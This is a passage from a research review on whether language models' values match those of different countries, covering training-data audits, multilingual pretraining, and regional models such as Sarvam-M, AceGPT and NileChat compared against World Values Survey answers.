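Their work also shows how sampling can distort an audit. An earlier version included only about 2% of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to lack both cultural material and tests of cultural ability. The gap in material disappeared once all the English text was included. Sahu and colleagues also sampled English lightly, which could hide material from English-speaking countries in the same way.

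### Fine-tuning on cultural examples and with cultural labels

Sahu and colleagues also tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. For training data, they translated 50,000 English Dolci prompts into 66 other languages, which gave them about 3.1 million examples.

For the first remedy, the researchers fine-tuned the finished assistant further on only the 474,800 examples with a cultural label. For the second, they trained the base model on all the examples, adding labels for culture, subject, task, place and language after the prompt and again before the answer. To help the model learn the labels, they removed all of them from half of the prompts and dropped others at random. They also trained a control model on the same examples without labels.

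The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests.

| Test | Assistant | Assistant after cultural fine-tuning | Base model tuned without labels | Base model tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
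| GlobalMMLU-Lite (general knowledge) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

Concentrating on cultural examples barely changed the cultural scores and lowered the mathematics score by five points. Adding labels worked better, raising scores by 8.0 points on NormAd and 6.0 on BBQ, though everyday cultural knowledge declined slightly.

The NormAd gain depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the model trained with labels scored 64.7%, below the control's 68.6%. Each result comes from a single run. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the culture label, because the model was also trained with the other four kinds of label.

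None of the tests measures survey alignment. In NormAd, for example, a model might have to judge whether a guest in Zimbabwe behaved acceptably by bringing her host a box of pastries. A model could judge every such case correctly and still advise Zimbabwean users to put their own plans before their parents' wishes.

### Is cultural knowledge missing or unexpressed?

In their audit, subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", Sahu and colleagues respond to the view that models have already learned enough about the world's cultures and need only the right prompt.

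For some facts, the data seems to limit what a model knows. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, asked OLMo-7B about food and clothing in 110 cultures and checked its answers against its pretraining text. The model produced more memorized items for cultures that appear often in the text, and none for some that appear rarely. But *The Masked Advantage* (2026) and *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) report that models often have local knowledge that they show only when the language or wording of a question brings it out.

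The audit fits the second view better than its subtitle suggests. If most pretraining documents contain cultural material, the shortage is in post-training. The more successful remedy added labels but no cultural examples. Cohere acknowledges in *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the labels do not make the data "more cultural" and only make the existing content more explicit.

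The weak result from cultural fine-tuning doesn't refute the missing-data view, because the fine-tuning examples were translations of prompts already in Dolci and so added little about countries underrepresented in Dolci. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural data is needed for alignment, or how much of what a model learns in pretraining is lost later.

### What a count cannot show about values

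Much of the content labeled cultural in the audit has little to do with values. Knowledge and general culture are the largest categories in every dataset, ahead of preference, the category closest to World Values Survey questions. Command A also labeled nearly all translation requests as cultural, including a request to translate a scene about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. Translation requests make up about 28% of the cultural items in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM combined.

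The amount of material about a country also does not predict whose values a model will share. India is the most frequent place in the cultural parts of both CulturaX and Dolci, but the models that Tao and colleagues tested expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those models learned from other data, so the comparison is loose. Still, a place label records what a text is about, not who wrote it, so an American travel blog about India would count the same as an Indian newspaper column about it.

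A text's effect on a model depends on its wording as well as its topic. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages that covered the same animal-welfare topics but differed in one feature of their language. In one pair, freeing a trapped animal was either a "moral duty" or a "protocol". They then fine-tuned small base models on 100 passages of one kind or the other and measured how strongly the models preferred answers that favored animal welfare. For Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 0.774 before fine-tuning, moral vocabulary raised the preference score by 0.174 relative to neutral wording, while hedged language lowered it by 0.142 relative to assertive wording. A count by topic would treat all of these training sets as equal. Such counts may also miss the effects of wording in texts about marriage or religion, though Brazilek and Dunn tested only animal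 welfare.

A small share of the data can also have a large effect. Dolci's 12% is about 180,000 cultural prompts, whereas training sets built from only 200 survey questions made Llama 3.1 8B partisan. A shortage of cultural material does not by itself favor any country, since a mathematics problem is no closer to Finnish values than to Jordanian ones. Sahu and colleagues warn that technical training could make models forget cultural knowledge. The skew would grow if models forgot the rarer cultures first, but the audit did not test this.

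The audit left out the answers, which may matter most. A prompt about whether to take a job abroad while one's parents are aging might get no cultural label, but the answer has to weigh personal ambition against family duty. Ettinger and colleagues replaced some of the older models' answers in Dolci with answers from GPT-4.1. A swap like that could change the values a model learns to express without changing the audit's count.

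## Does pretraining on more languages bring survey answers closer to their speakers'?

Counts of cultural material show only what a model could have learned, so researchers compare the survey answers of models pretrained on different mixes of languages to find out what they learned. If English-heavy pretraining causes the skew, models pretrained on more Arabic or Danish text should answer more like Egyptians or Danes, at least when asked in those languages. Comparisons so far haven't consistently shown this pattern. But nearly all of them involve models that also differ in size, age and post-training, so they can't rule the effect out.

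### Language skills and survey alignment

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. It compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

They prompted the model to write plausible summaries of a researcher's interviews with ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether abortion is justifiable. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the citizens lived. GPT-3.5-turbo then labeled each summary as for or against. If seven of ten invented Danes accept abortion, the model's score on that topic is 0.7, and the human score is the share of real Danes who accept it. Alignment is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures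 how closely the model's ranking of topics by acceptance matches the country's.

Because only the order counts, this measure doesn't detect a uniform shift. A model whose simulated Danes were 15 points more tolerant than real ones on every topic would still score a perfect 1. The best actual score was about 0.4, while real answers from different countries mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95.

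Rystrøm and colleagues then used a regression to predict alignment from a model's language skill and its self-consistency. They measured language skill by the model's average score on benchmarks in the language, and self-consistency by how well its answers on a topic agree when the prompt is reworded. The regression fits a separate slope for language skill in each language and model family. For Gemma, better language skills went with closer alignment in all four languages. The table shows the slopes for the OpenAI models. Its last column, from a second regression, shows how many of the six models were significantly closer to American opinion than to opinion where the language is native.

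| Language | Slope for OpenAI models | p-value | Models with an American lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 | 5 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0 of 6 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help only up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. Scores on a test of Danish idioms are compatible with this. The Gemma models scored between 11.5% and 80.2%, while the OpenAI models all scored 82.0% or higher.

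Neither result measures pretraining directly, though. Larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks whatever the mix of languages in their training data, and the English set includes arithmetic and programming. Each family has three models, so Gemma's positive slopes may mean only that larger models do better at both tasks.

### Why steadier models score higher

Self-consistency predicted alignment better than language skill did, with a coefficient of 0.62. Every model was less consistent than the human data, in which repeated resamples of a country's respondents correlate at 0.66 to 0.84.

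Part of this link is arithmetic, because random variation in a set of scores weakens its correlation with anything else. If a model's scores correlate at only 0.25 from one run to the next, we can't expect them to correlate with the survey at more than about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25), even if the model would match the country perfectly without the noise. A model that varies less between runs can therefore correlate better with the survey than another model with the same average answers.

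The regression may also understate the benefit of language skill. If a model that is better at Danish answers more consistently in Danish, and its alignment rises as a result, that gain would appear in the regression as an effect of consistency.

### Can Danish and Dutch separate pretraining from post-training?

Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, and because answers in these languages should differ depending on which stage of training gives models their values. If the values come from pretraining text, a Danish prompt should produce answers that reflect what Danes have written, even though Danish is a small part of that text. If they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should lean American.

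The results don't show whether the American lean comes from pretraining or post-training. Each model had the same post-training whatever the language of the prompt, so post-training alone can't explain why five models leaned American in Dutch and none did in Portuguese. But the lean in Dutch could also come from pretraining, because a model that learned from far more English than Dutch may carry what it learned from English into its Dutch answers. In that case, both explanations predict the same result. Testing base models would have helped, because an American lean in a base model can't come from post-training.

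The design also assumes that the language of a prompt indicates the country, which *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) gives reason to doubt. When the prompt described no respondent, asking value questions in Arabic did not move the answers of JEV, the system under test, toward the Saudi pattern. Most of the effect of switching to Arabic came from the wording of the translated questions.

The language of a prompt changes what models write, but not clearly in the direction of local values. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had eleven models from five countries write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics, such as immigration, in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. Most of the variation came from the exact wording of the prompt. Of the 12% that was systematic, prompt language accounted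 for 62% and the choice of model for 12%.

The models also shifted in similar ways. The average pattern of ten models correlated at 0.61 with that of the eleventh. Similar pretraining text could explain this, but so could the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the pattern followed cultural values and found no match beyond chance, though with only 16 languages they would probably have missed a moderate one.

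### Egyptian and American respondents

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) addresses the question more directly by comparing models with different pretraining languages. The researchers selected 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same age, sex, class, education and marital status. They described each person to the models, including the region where the person lived, and asked for that person's answers to 30 survey questions in English and in Arabic. The scores therefore measure how well the models can be steered toward a described person's answers, and provide little evidence about the answers they give by default.

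The hard score is the percentage of answers that match the real respondent's exactly. The soft score gives partial credit for answers that are close on ordered scales. AlKhamissi and colleagues left out questions on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed. The table shows averages across English and Arabic prompts.

| Model | Pretraining text | Egypt, soft / hard | United States, soft / hard |
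|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 48.6 / 26.0 | 64.9 / 39.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Mostly English | 46.3 / 24.5 | 63.1 / 36.7 |
| mT0-XXL 13B | Many languages | 45.9 / 27.9 | 55.5 / 31.4 |

On the soft score, the multilingual mT0 matches Americans better than Egyptians by 9.6 points, compared with 16.8 for LLaMA-2. But the gap is smaller mainly because mT0 matches Americans less well. It matches Egyptians slightly worse than LLaMA-2 does on the soft score and about 3.5 points better on the hard score. A model that was worse at simulating survey respondents in general could also show a smaller gap.

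Arabic prompts raised GPT-3.5's soft score for Egypt by 3.1 points and lowered LLaMA-2's by 3.3. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute LLaMA-2's drop to a lack of Arabic in its pretraining, which left it with little information about Egyptian culture. The drop could also reflect poor comprehension of the Arabic questions. GPT-3.5 was also trained mostly on English, so a high share of English doesn't by itself prevent Arabic prompts from helping.

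The results for mT0 are harder to explain. It matched Americans 4.6 soft points better when prompted in Arabic than in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues blame the "curse of multilinguality", a fixed-size model's tendency to do worse in each language as it learns more of them. That might explain weak scores in general, but not why Arabic prompts would bring the model closer to Americans. For Egypt, the small advantage of Arabic prompts reverses when the analysis includes the questions on which the matched respondents agreed.

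AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that a pretraining mix richer in a culture's languages improves a model's alignment with that culture. The comparison of mT0 with LLaMA-2 only weakly supports this conclusion. Their better evidence is AceGPT, a version of LLaMA-2 trained further on Arabic and English.

### Yi, Llama 3 and phi-3

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, are more positive about multilingual text. They asked several families of open models 209 World Values Survey questions, naming one of 55 countries in each prompt, and correlated the models' average answers with those of each country. Most models matched Western countries best. For example, when asked about South Korea, Llama-2-70B-Chat gave a 65% probability that sex before marriage is justifiable, though 85% of respondents there said it never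 is. The model also overestimated how many Japanese people believe in heaven, so its errors were not all in a liberal direction.

Two model families did better on non-Western countries. Yi, which a Chinese company trained on large amounts of English and Chinese text, had markedly higher correlations with these countries. The Llama 3 base models matched Asian countries better than the Llama 2 base models did, and more than 5% of Llama 3's pretraining text is in languages other than English. Kim and Baek infer that multilingual text improves a model's grasp of other cultures.

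Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 can't isolate the effect of the language mix, because the amount of training data also grew, from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. A five percent non-English share of 15 trillion is 750 billion tokens, more than a third of all the text Llama 2 was pretrained on. The amount of English also rose severalfold, and much of that text could be about Asia. Yi differs from both models in developer and data sources as well as languages.

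Other results from the same study suggest that general ability matters at least as much. Larger models' answers correlated better with human answers than those of smaller models from the same family. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, outscored the multilingual Llama 3 8B. Kim and Baek credit phi-3's synthetic training data, and guess that larger models generated it, so that it reflects their broad knowledge of cultures. If so, a model can learn to predict a country's answers without a multilingual corpus.

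Because every prompt named a country, these results also measure steerability and not default answers.

### Models built to be multilingual

The first attempt to compare multilingual models with value surveys predates chatbots. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) studied mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, each trained to fill in missing words in text from about 100 languages. These models were not post-trained as assistants, so any values they expressed came from pretraining.

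The researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "important" or "unimportant", and translated them into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country. They checked which word each model gave a higher probability. The models' answers differed between languages, but the differences did not match those in the surveys. Across eleven topics and three models, correlations with the World Values Survey ranged from −0.38 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. Answers also often differed from model to model, even between mBERT and XLM, which were both trained on Wikipedia.

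Arora and colleagues point out that the editors of a language's Wikipedia are a small group who don't represent the country's population. Training on more text in a language may therefore bring a model closer to the people who write online in it without bringing it closer to the average survey respondent. The test was also weak, because with 13 countries a correlation must exceed roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant, and a choice between two words is a crude measure of a value.

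In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) gave five newer models almost the same sentences. One was BLOOMz, whose pretraining text was only about 30% English. BLOOMz and mT0 seem to be the only text-generating models with a deliberately balanced pretraining mix that researchers have compared with World Values Survey answers. BLOOMz did worst of the five in every language tested. In English, 197 of its 237 answers failed to match American opinion, compared with 97 to 117 for the other four.

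However, Choenni and Shutova asked each question ten times and counted it as misaligned unless all ten answers matched the country's majority. A model that gave the majority answer 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). They report that BLOOMz was less consistent than the other models, so its poor results may reflect noise more than foreign values. Cohere's Command R, which had the fewest misaligned answers in English, was also built to be multilingual. It ran at a low temperature, which makes answers less random.

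BLOOM's pretraining languages also don't include German, Greek or Turkish, although Choenni and Shutova count them as supported. Its scores in those languages are therefore weak evidence of the effect of balanced pretraining.

One result does suggest that BLOOMz favors the United States less. When Choenni and Shutova added five example answers from the relevant country to each prompt, 51% of BLOOMz's misaligned answers improved in English, compared with 59% in Vietnamese and 53% in Bengali, so the examples evidently did not work best for American values.

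The poor results of BLOOMz and mT0 could also come from their fine-tuning, which weakens them as evidence about pretraining. The same project produced both by fine-tuning multilingual base models on a large collection of language tasks, a process very different from the training of a modern chatbot.

Newer multilingual models would make better tests, but their developers mostly report results on knowledge and language skills. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, includes several tests of regional knowledge. Apertus 8B scored 62.1% on questions about Switzerland, compared with 52.5% for the mainly English Olmo 2 7B, but on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, it scored 55.2% to Olmo's 69.5%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also covers multilingual and cultural benchmarks, and *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) gives results by language for common sense and general knowledge. Like the NormAd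 scores in the audit by Sahu and colleagues, these results do not measure survey alignment.

### A Chinese model and an American one

Models from different countries can differ much more. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 200 questions about individualism and respect for hierarchy. In one, an engineer named Meiling must choose between a career-defining project of her own and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her project first, and ERNIE Bot told her to help the team.

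GPT-4 averaged 1.21 and ERNIE Bot −0.89 on a scale from −2 (collectivist) to 2 (individualist). For acceptance of hierarchy, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot 0.76. Fenech-Borg and colleagues conclude that models inherit a "cultural gene" from their training text.

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The two models also differ in their post-training data and their developers' policies, and either could make ERNIE Bot put the team first. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, asked each one once, and compared the results with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's national scores for the two traits, without asking people in either country the same questions.

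One model also can't represent all of a country's models. Nguyen and Ahmad placed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, among other models, in the self-expressive half of the cultural map, but we would expect it to show Chinese values if Chinese pretraining text reliably produced them.

### Changing only the language mix

The cleanest evidence that adding a language changes a model comes from an experiment that didn't use a survey. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design and training recipe. Some learned only English, and the others learned English plus one of eight languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German.

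The researchers then compared how the models represent English concepts internally. They used 3,000 common words to align the internal coordinates of two models, then checked where 1,000 other concepts fell between pairs of opposites, such as individual and collective or sacred and secular. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the concepts more than changing the random seed of an English-only model did. This difference remained when both models saw the same amount of English, and when they had the same total amount of training. The direction depended on the added language, so the same concept could move toward "individual" with one language and toward "collective" with another.

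This makes it plausible that a different language mix would change a model's values even in English. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure what the models write, and they trained only one model for each combination of languages and training conditions. The models were also tiny and learned from about 100 million tokens, roughly 1/59,000 of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the language mix in a larger model's pretraining data and then compared the model's answers with national surveys. Such an experiment could train four versions of one model on the same English text, with three of them also trained on an equal amount of additional data.

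| Version | Added text | What a comparison with version B would show |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The effect of adding Arabic |
| B | Text by Arabic-speaking writers | (reference) |
| C | English text translated into Arabic | Whether the writers matter, or only the language |
| D | More English | Whether any extra text would have done the same |

All four models would need to be large enough to answer survey questions reliably, and the researchers would have to repeat each run with several seeds. They could test the base models first and then post-train every version in the same two ways, one with American raters and one with Egyptian raters, in case one stage of training hides the effect of the other.

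The default answers in each language would be the most informative results. If version B moved toward Egyptian opinion in both English and Arabic, the English-heavy mix would be a cause of the skew for everyone who uses such models. If it moved only in Arabic, a broader mix would help Arabic speakers but leave the English answers unchanged. If version C moved as far as version B, the improvement would come from a better command of Arabic, since the translated text would contain no more Egyptian opinion than the English original.

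## Do models trained further for one region share its values?

Pretraining several large models to isolate the effect of local text is expensive. It is cheaper to adapt an existing model, as developers in many countries do. They give it continued pretraining (more next-word training) on text in their own languages, fine-tune it on instructions in those languages, or do both. If local text carries local values, these regional models should answer more like the people they serve than the original models do. Models built for India show little sign of this. Two models adapted to Arabic did move toward local answers, but it is unclear how much of the shift reflects local values.

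### Indian models on the cultural map

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models made for Indian languages with six global models. The Indic models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, and the global ones were GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Aya. Each model answered the ten questions behind the cultural map 100 times, across ten wordings of the prompt.

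When the prompt named no country, every Indic model was farther from India on the map than the United States is. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe an average US respondent as a closer proxy for Indian values than any of these models.

A model can be farther from India than the United States is without holding American values. Suppose the United States is two units to the right of India on the map. A model 1.5 units directly above the United States is 2.5 units from India, so American answers would be a better guess at Indian ones than the model's answers, although the model differs from both countries. Some of the Indic models seem to be in this position. Asking the questions in Hindi brought them 18% closer to India on average, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this was a side effect of a move toward the United States.

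Telling the models to answer as an average Indian brought the global models about 20% closer to India, but the Indic models only 6% closer. Sarvam-M was the only Indic model to get closer to India than the United States is, and it did so only under some prompts. Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built on, was even closer to India.

### Opinions, customs and etiquette

The researchers also chose 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans disagree, and used Jensen–Shannon similarity to compare the models' answers with each country's. They tested knowledge of local practices with 46 questions about India from CulturalBench and 29 Indian etiquette scenarios from NormAd. Four of the Indic models have a known global parent in the study, so they can be compared before and after their further training.

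| Global parent → Indic model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian customs, % correct | Indian etiquette, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |

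The Indic models do better on the opinion scores than on the map. The four compared with their parents are all more similar to Indian opinion than their parents are, and in three of the four pairs the lean toward American opinion shrinks or disappears. The claim about the average American doesn't hold for these questions either. Indian and American opinion have a similarity of 0.48, and four of the six Indic models (Nanda, at 0.54, and the four above except Sarvam-M) are more similar to Indian opinion than that.

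But the models also became more similar to American opinion, which suggests that the gains came from spreading their answers over more options. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option scores badly with any divided population, so spreading the answers out raises its similarity to both countries. One question is whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Indians are split fairly evenly over the five possible responses, including a refusal to answer, while 63% of Americans chose "very bad". A model that picked among the five at random would score about 0.86 with India and 0.54 with the United States.

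Gajendra and Airavata may be close to guessing on some questions. On Indian etiquette, they scored barely above the 33% expected by chance, and only 39% and 41% when the prompt stated the relevant norm. Their even balance between Indian and American opinion could therefore come from weak comprehension. Sarvam-M, the most capable of the six, rated military rule "very bad" with a probability of 98%, almost the same as Llama 3.1's 99%. Over all 94 questions, it leaned toward American opinion by 22% of the maximum possible. None of the Indic models leaned significantly toward Indian opinion when asked in English with no country named. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra did, by 7% and 4%.

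The results on practices are worse. Only Aryabhatta gained knowledge of Indian customs, and it lost ten points on etiquette. Sarvam-M lost 26 points on etiquette, or between seven and eight of the 29 scenarios. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Sarvam-M judged this acceptable, but Mistral did not. Sarvam-M did four points better than Mistral on American etiquette, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the drop.

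These comparisons don't isolate the effect of Indian text. Agarwal and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of the parent models, but many developers of the Indic models started from a base model and did their own instruction tuning. So the two models in a pair may differ in all of their post-training as well as in their exposure to Indian languages.

### Writing with an Indian model

To see whether the differences matter in use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write about their favorite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking a boss for vacation. Some wrote unaided, while others got suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M given a note that the user was Indian.

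The researchers measured how closely each assisted text resembled the unaided ones on the same subject. The average similarity was only slightly higher with Sarvam-M (0.575) than with GPT-4o (0.559). For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, however, it suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is a Fourth of July custom in the United States.

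With the note about the user, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions stayed generic, with "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of "lights and laughter". The average similarity was 0.578, not significantly different from the average without the note. Naming the country changed which dishes and festivals the model suggested much more than how it described them.

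### The dispute over AceGPT

According to *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025), the makers of AceGPT, an Arabic adaptation of Llama 2, market it as better aligned with Arab culture, but this label treats many different societies as one. Two research groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether the extra training worked.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter chat versions of AceGPT and Llama 2 in their simulation of matched Egyptian and American survey respondents. The table gives soft scores, which credit close answers, and then hard scores.

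| Respondents and prompt language | Llama 2, soft / hard | AceGPT, soft / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptians, Arabic | 44.7 / 23.3 | 49.5 / 30.6 |
| Egyptians, English | 48.0 / 25.6 | 46.2 / 28.8 |
| Americans, Arabic | 62.3 / 36.0 | 51.1 / 25.5 |
| Americans, English | 63.9 / 37.4 | 54.6 / 29.9 |

Averaged over both languages, the soft-score gap in favor of Americans fell from 16.8 points to 5.0. Nearly 90% of that drop came from worse agreement with Americans, which AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret as forgetting. AceGPT's rate of exact matches with Egyptians rose to 29.7%, slightly above its 27.7% with Americans.

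Some of that rise may be an artifact of the scoring. The matched Egyptian and American disagree on every scored question, so a model that stops giving the American's answer may give the Egyptian's by chance. On a question with four options, guessing would match each of them 25% of the time. The gain with Arabic prompts is the best evidence of a real shift, because both the soft and hard scores rose, by 4.8 and 7.3 points.

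Nguyen and Ahmad see AceGPT as a counterexample to the idea that training text determines a model's cultural position. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version in English and told it only that it was a human being. Under all 30 prompts, it refused to say how proud it was of its nationality, and under some it also refused to answer other questions. These refusals prevented them from placing it on the cultural map.

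Both findings can be true because the groups tested different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked whether a larger AceGPT could answer as an Egyptian described in the prompt, and found the clearest improvement in Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad asked a smaller AceGPT for its default answers in English. Even in the first study, AceGPT's soft score with Egyptians was lower than Llama 2's when the prompts were in English. Nguyen and Ahmad didn't test Llama 2, so they couldn't have seen a shift from it in either direction. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) argues that safety training may suppress what a model knows about a culture, so a refusal isn't evidence that Arab views are missing.

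AceGPT refused the question on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral value to illustrate where it might fall. It landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby, and they base their claim that it did not move toward Arab values on this result. But on the horizontal axis, which measures self-expression, AceGPT scored about 0.5, while the ten models they could place scored from 0.88 to 6.05. This put AceGPT closer to the Arab countries on that axis than any of the ten. On the other axis it looked quite secular, though the filled-in answer could partly explain this, because strong national pride counts as a traditional value. Nguyen and Ahmad do not endorse the filled-in position, and it is too weak as evidence to show whether AceGPT moved toward Arab values.

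### Building local values into the training text

Most makers of regional models test the models' language skills but never check their values against a survey. In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) adapted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B to Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and checked its values against a survey.

Little written text exists in these dialects, so they had a larger model, Command R+, generate more. It translated millions of English educational texts into each dialect. It also wrote stories, essays, reviews, blog posts and conversations from the viewpoint of 1,200 invented people, whose descriptions came from Egyptian and Moroccan answers to the World Values Survey. Each prompt included local material, such as a news article or a proverb. Together with existing text in Arabic, English and French, the data for continued pretraining came to 98.6 billion words. Supervised fine-tuning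 followed, mostly on instructions translated from English.

El Mekki and colleagues measured survey alignment by giving each model survey questions in the local language and scoring every answer by the share of the country's respondents who chose it. For example, a model that picks an option chosen by 60% of Egyptians scores 0.6. NileChat beat the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B in 11 of 13 subject areas for each country. The exceptions were religious values in Morocco, political interest and participation in Egypt, and the postmaterialism index in both countries. That index measures whether people put goals such as free speech ahead of order and stable prices. Religion and postmaterialism both help determine a country's place on the cultural map, so NileChat may have improved least on some of the questions where cultural skew is greatest.

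The invented people and the test both came from the same survey, so the result partly measures whether a model can absorb survey answers from stories. NileChat also understood the dialects far better than Qwen did, scoring 73% against Qwen's 51% on a reading test in Egyptian Arabic and 70% against 41% in Moroccan. A model that misreads fewer questions will tend to choose popular answers more often, whatever its values. Comparing NileChat with a version trained on the same amount of dialect text, but without the invented people, would have separated their effect from that of better comprehension.

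Regional models from East Asia also reproduce a community's values less closely than a sample of its members does. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected value questionnaires from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They then tested how well models could reproduce each community's answers, using random subsets of the participants as a benchmark. Asking a model to play a member of the community helped both regional and global models, but the human subsets remained substantially closer. The simulated answers also varied less between demographic groups than the real ones, and were closer to the answers of people under 45 than to those of older people. The participants were not a nationally representative sample, so the study measures distance from these volunteers, not whole populations.

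### Too little local text, or the wrong instructions?

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pretraining. They also found, in the developers' technical reports, that almost all the Indic models relied on instruction data that was either translated from English or very small. These two problems need different remedies. If local text is too scarce, the models never learned Indian values well, but if the instruction data is at fault, they may have learned those values and then lost them. Translating an American answer about a job offer abroad into Hindi doesn't change its advice that the eldest son follow his own plans, and training on thousands of such answers could restore the original defaults.

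The scarcity explanation assumes that a model takes on the outlook of the text it is trained on, but an early experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained mT5, a multilingual model from before the chatbot era, on small sets of 2,000 or 10,000 sentences. The sentences came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, or from American and international news in English. They then asked the model 237 questions based on the World Values Survey in 13 languages, some of which were also used in the training.

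Training on just 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 35% of answers when the text came from Wikipedia or news, and between 9% and 43% when it came from scripture. But the language of the questions mattered more than the language or source of the training text. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language.

The changes also often reduced agreement with people in the matching country. Choenni and colleagues report that agreement with human answers mostly improved, but their comparison includes pairs such as Tagalog questions and German respondents. Among the four countries they examined, agreement between the model's answers in a country's language and the answers of its people rose only for Germany. It fell for Pakistan (Urdu), Serbia (Serbian) and Vietnam (Vietnamese), whether the training text was the Bible or the Quran. Much of this could be noise, because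 the smallest mT5, on which they focused, has only 300 million parameters and agreed poorly with every country before the further training. Still, the results show that a shift in survey answers after further training doesn't prove that the model has absorbed the values in the text.

Krutrim-2 looks like a better test of scarcity, because an Indian company appears to have pretrained it from scratch. It still leaned toward American opinion, scoring 0.46 for American opinion and 0.35 for Indian opinion. But an Indian company can pretrain on much the same English web text as an American one, so having an Indian developer doesn't guarantee that a model was trained on Indian text.

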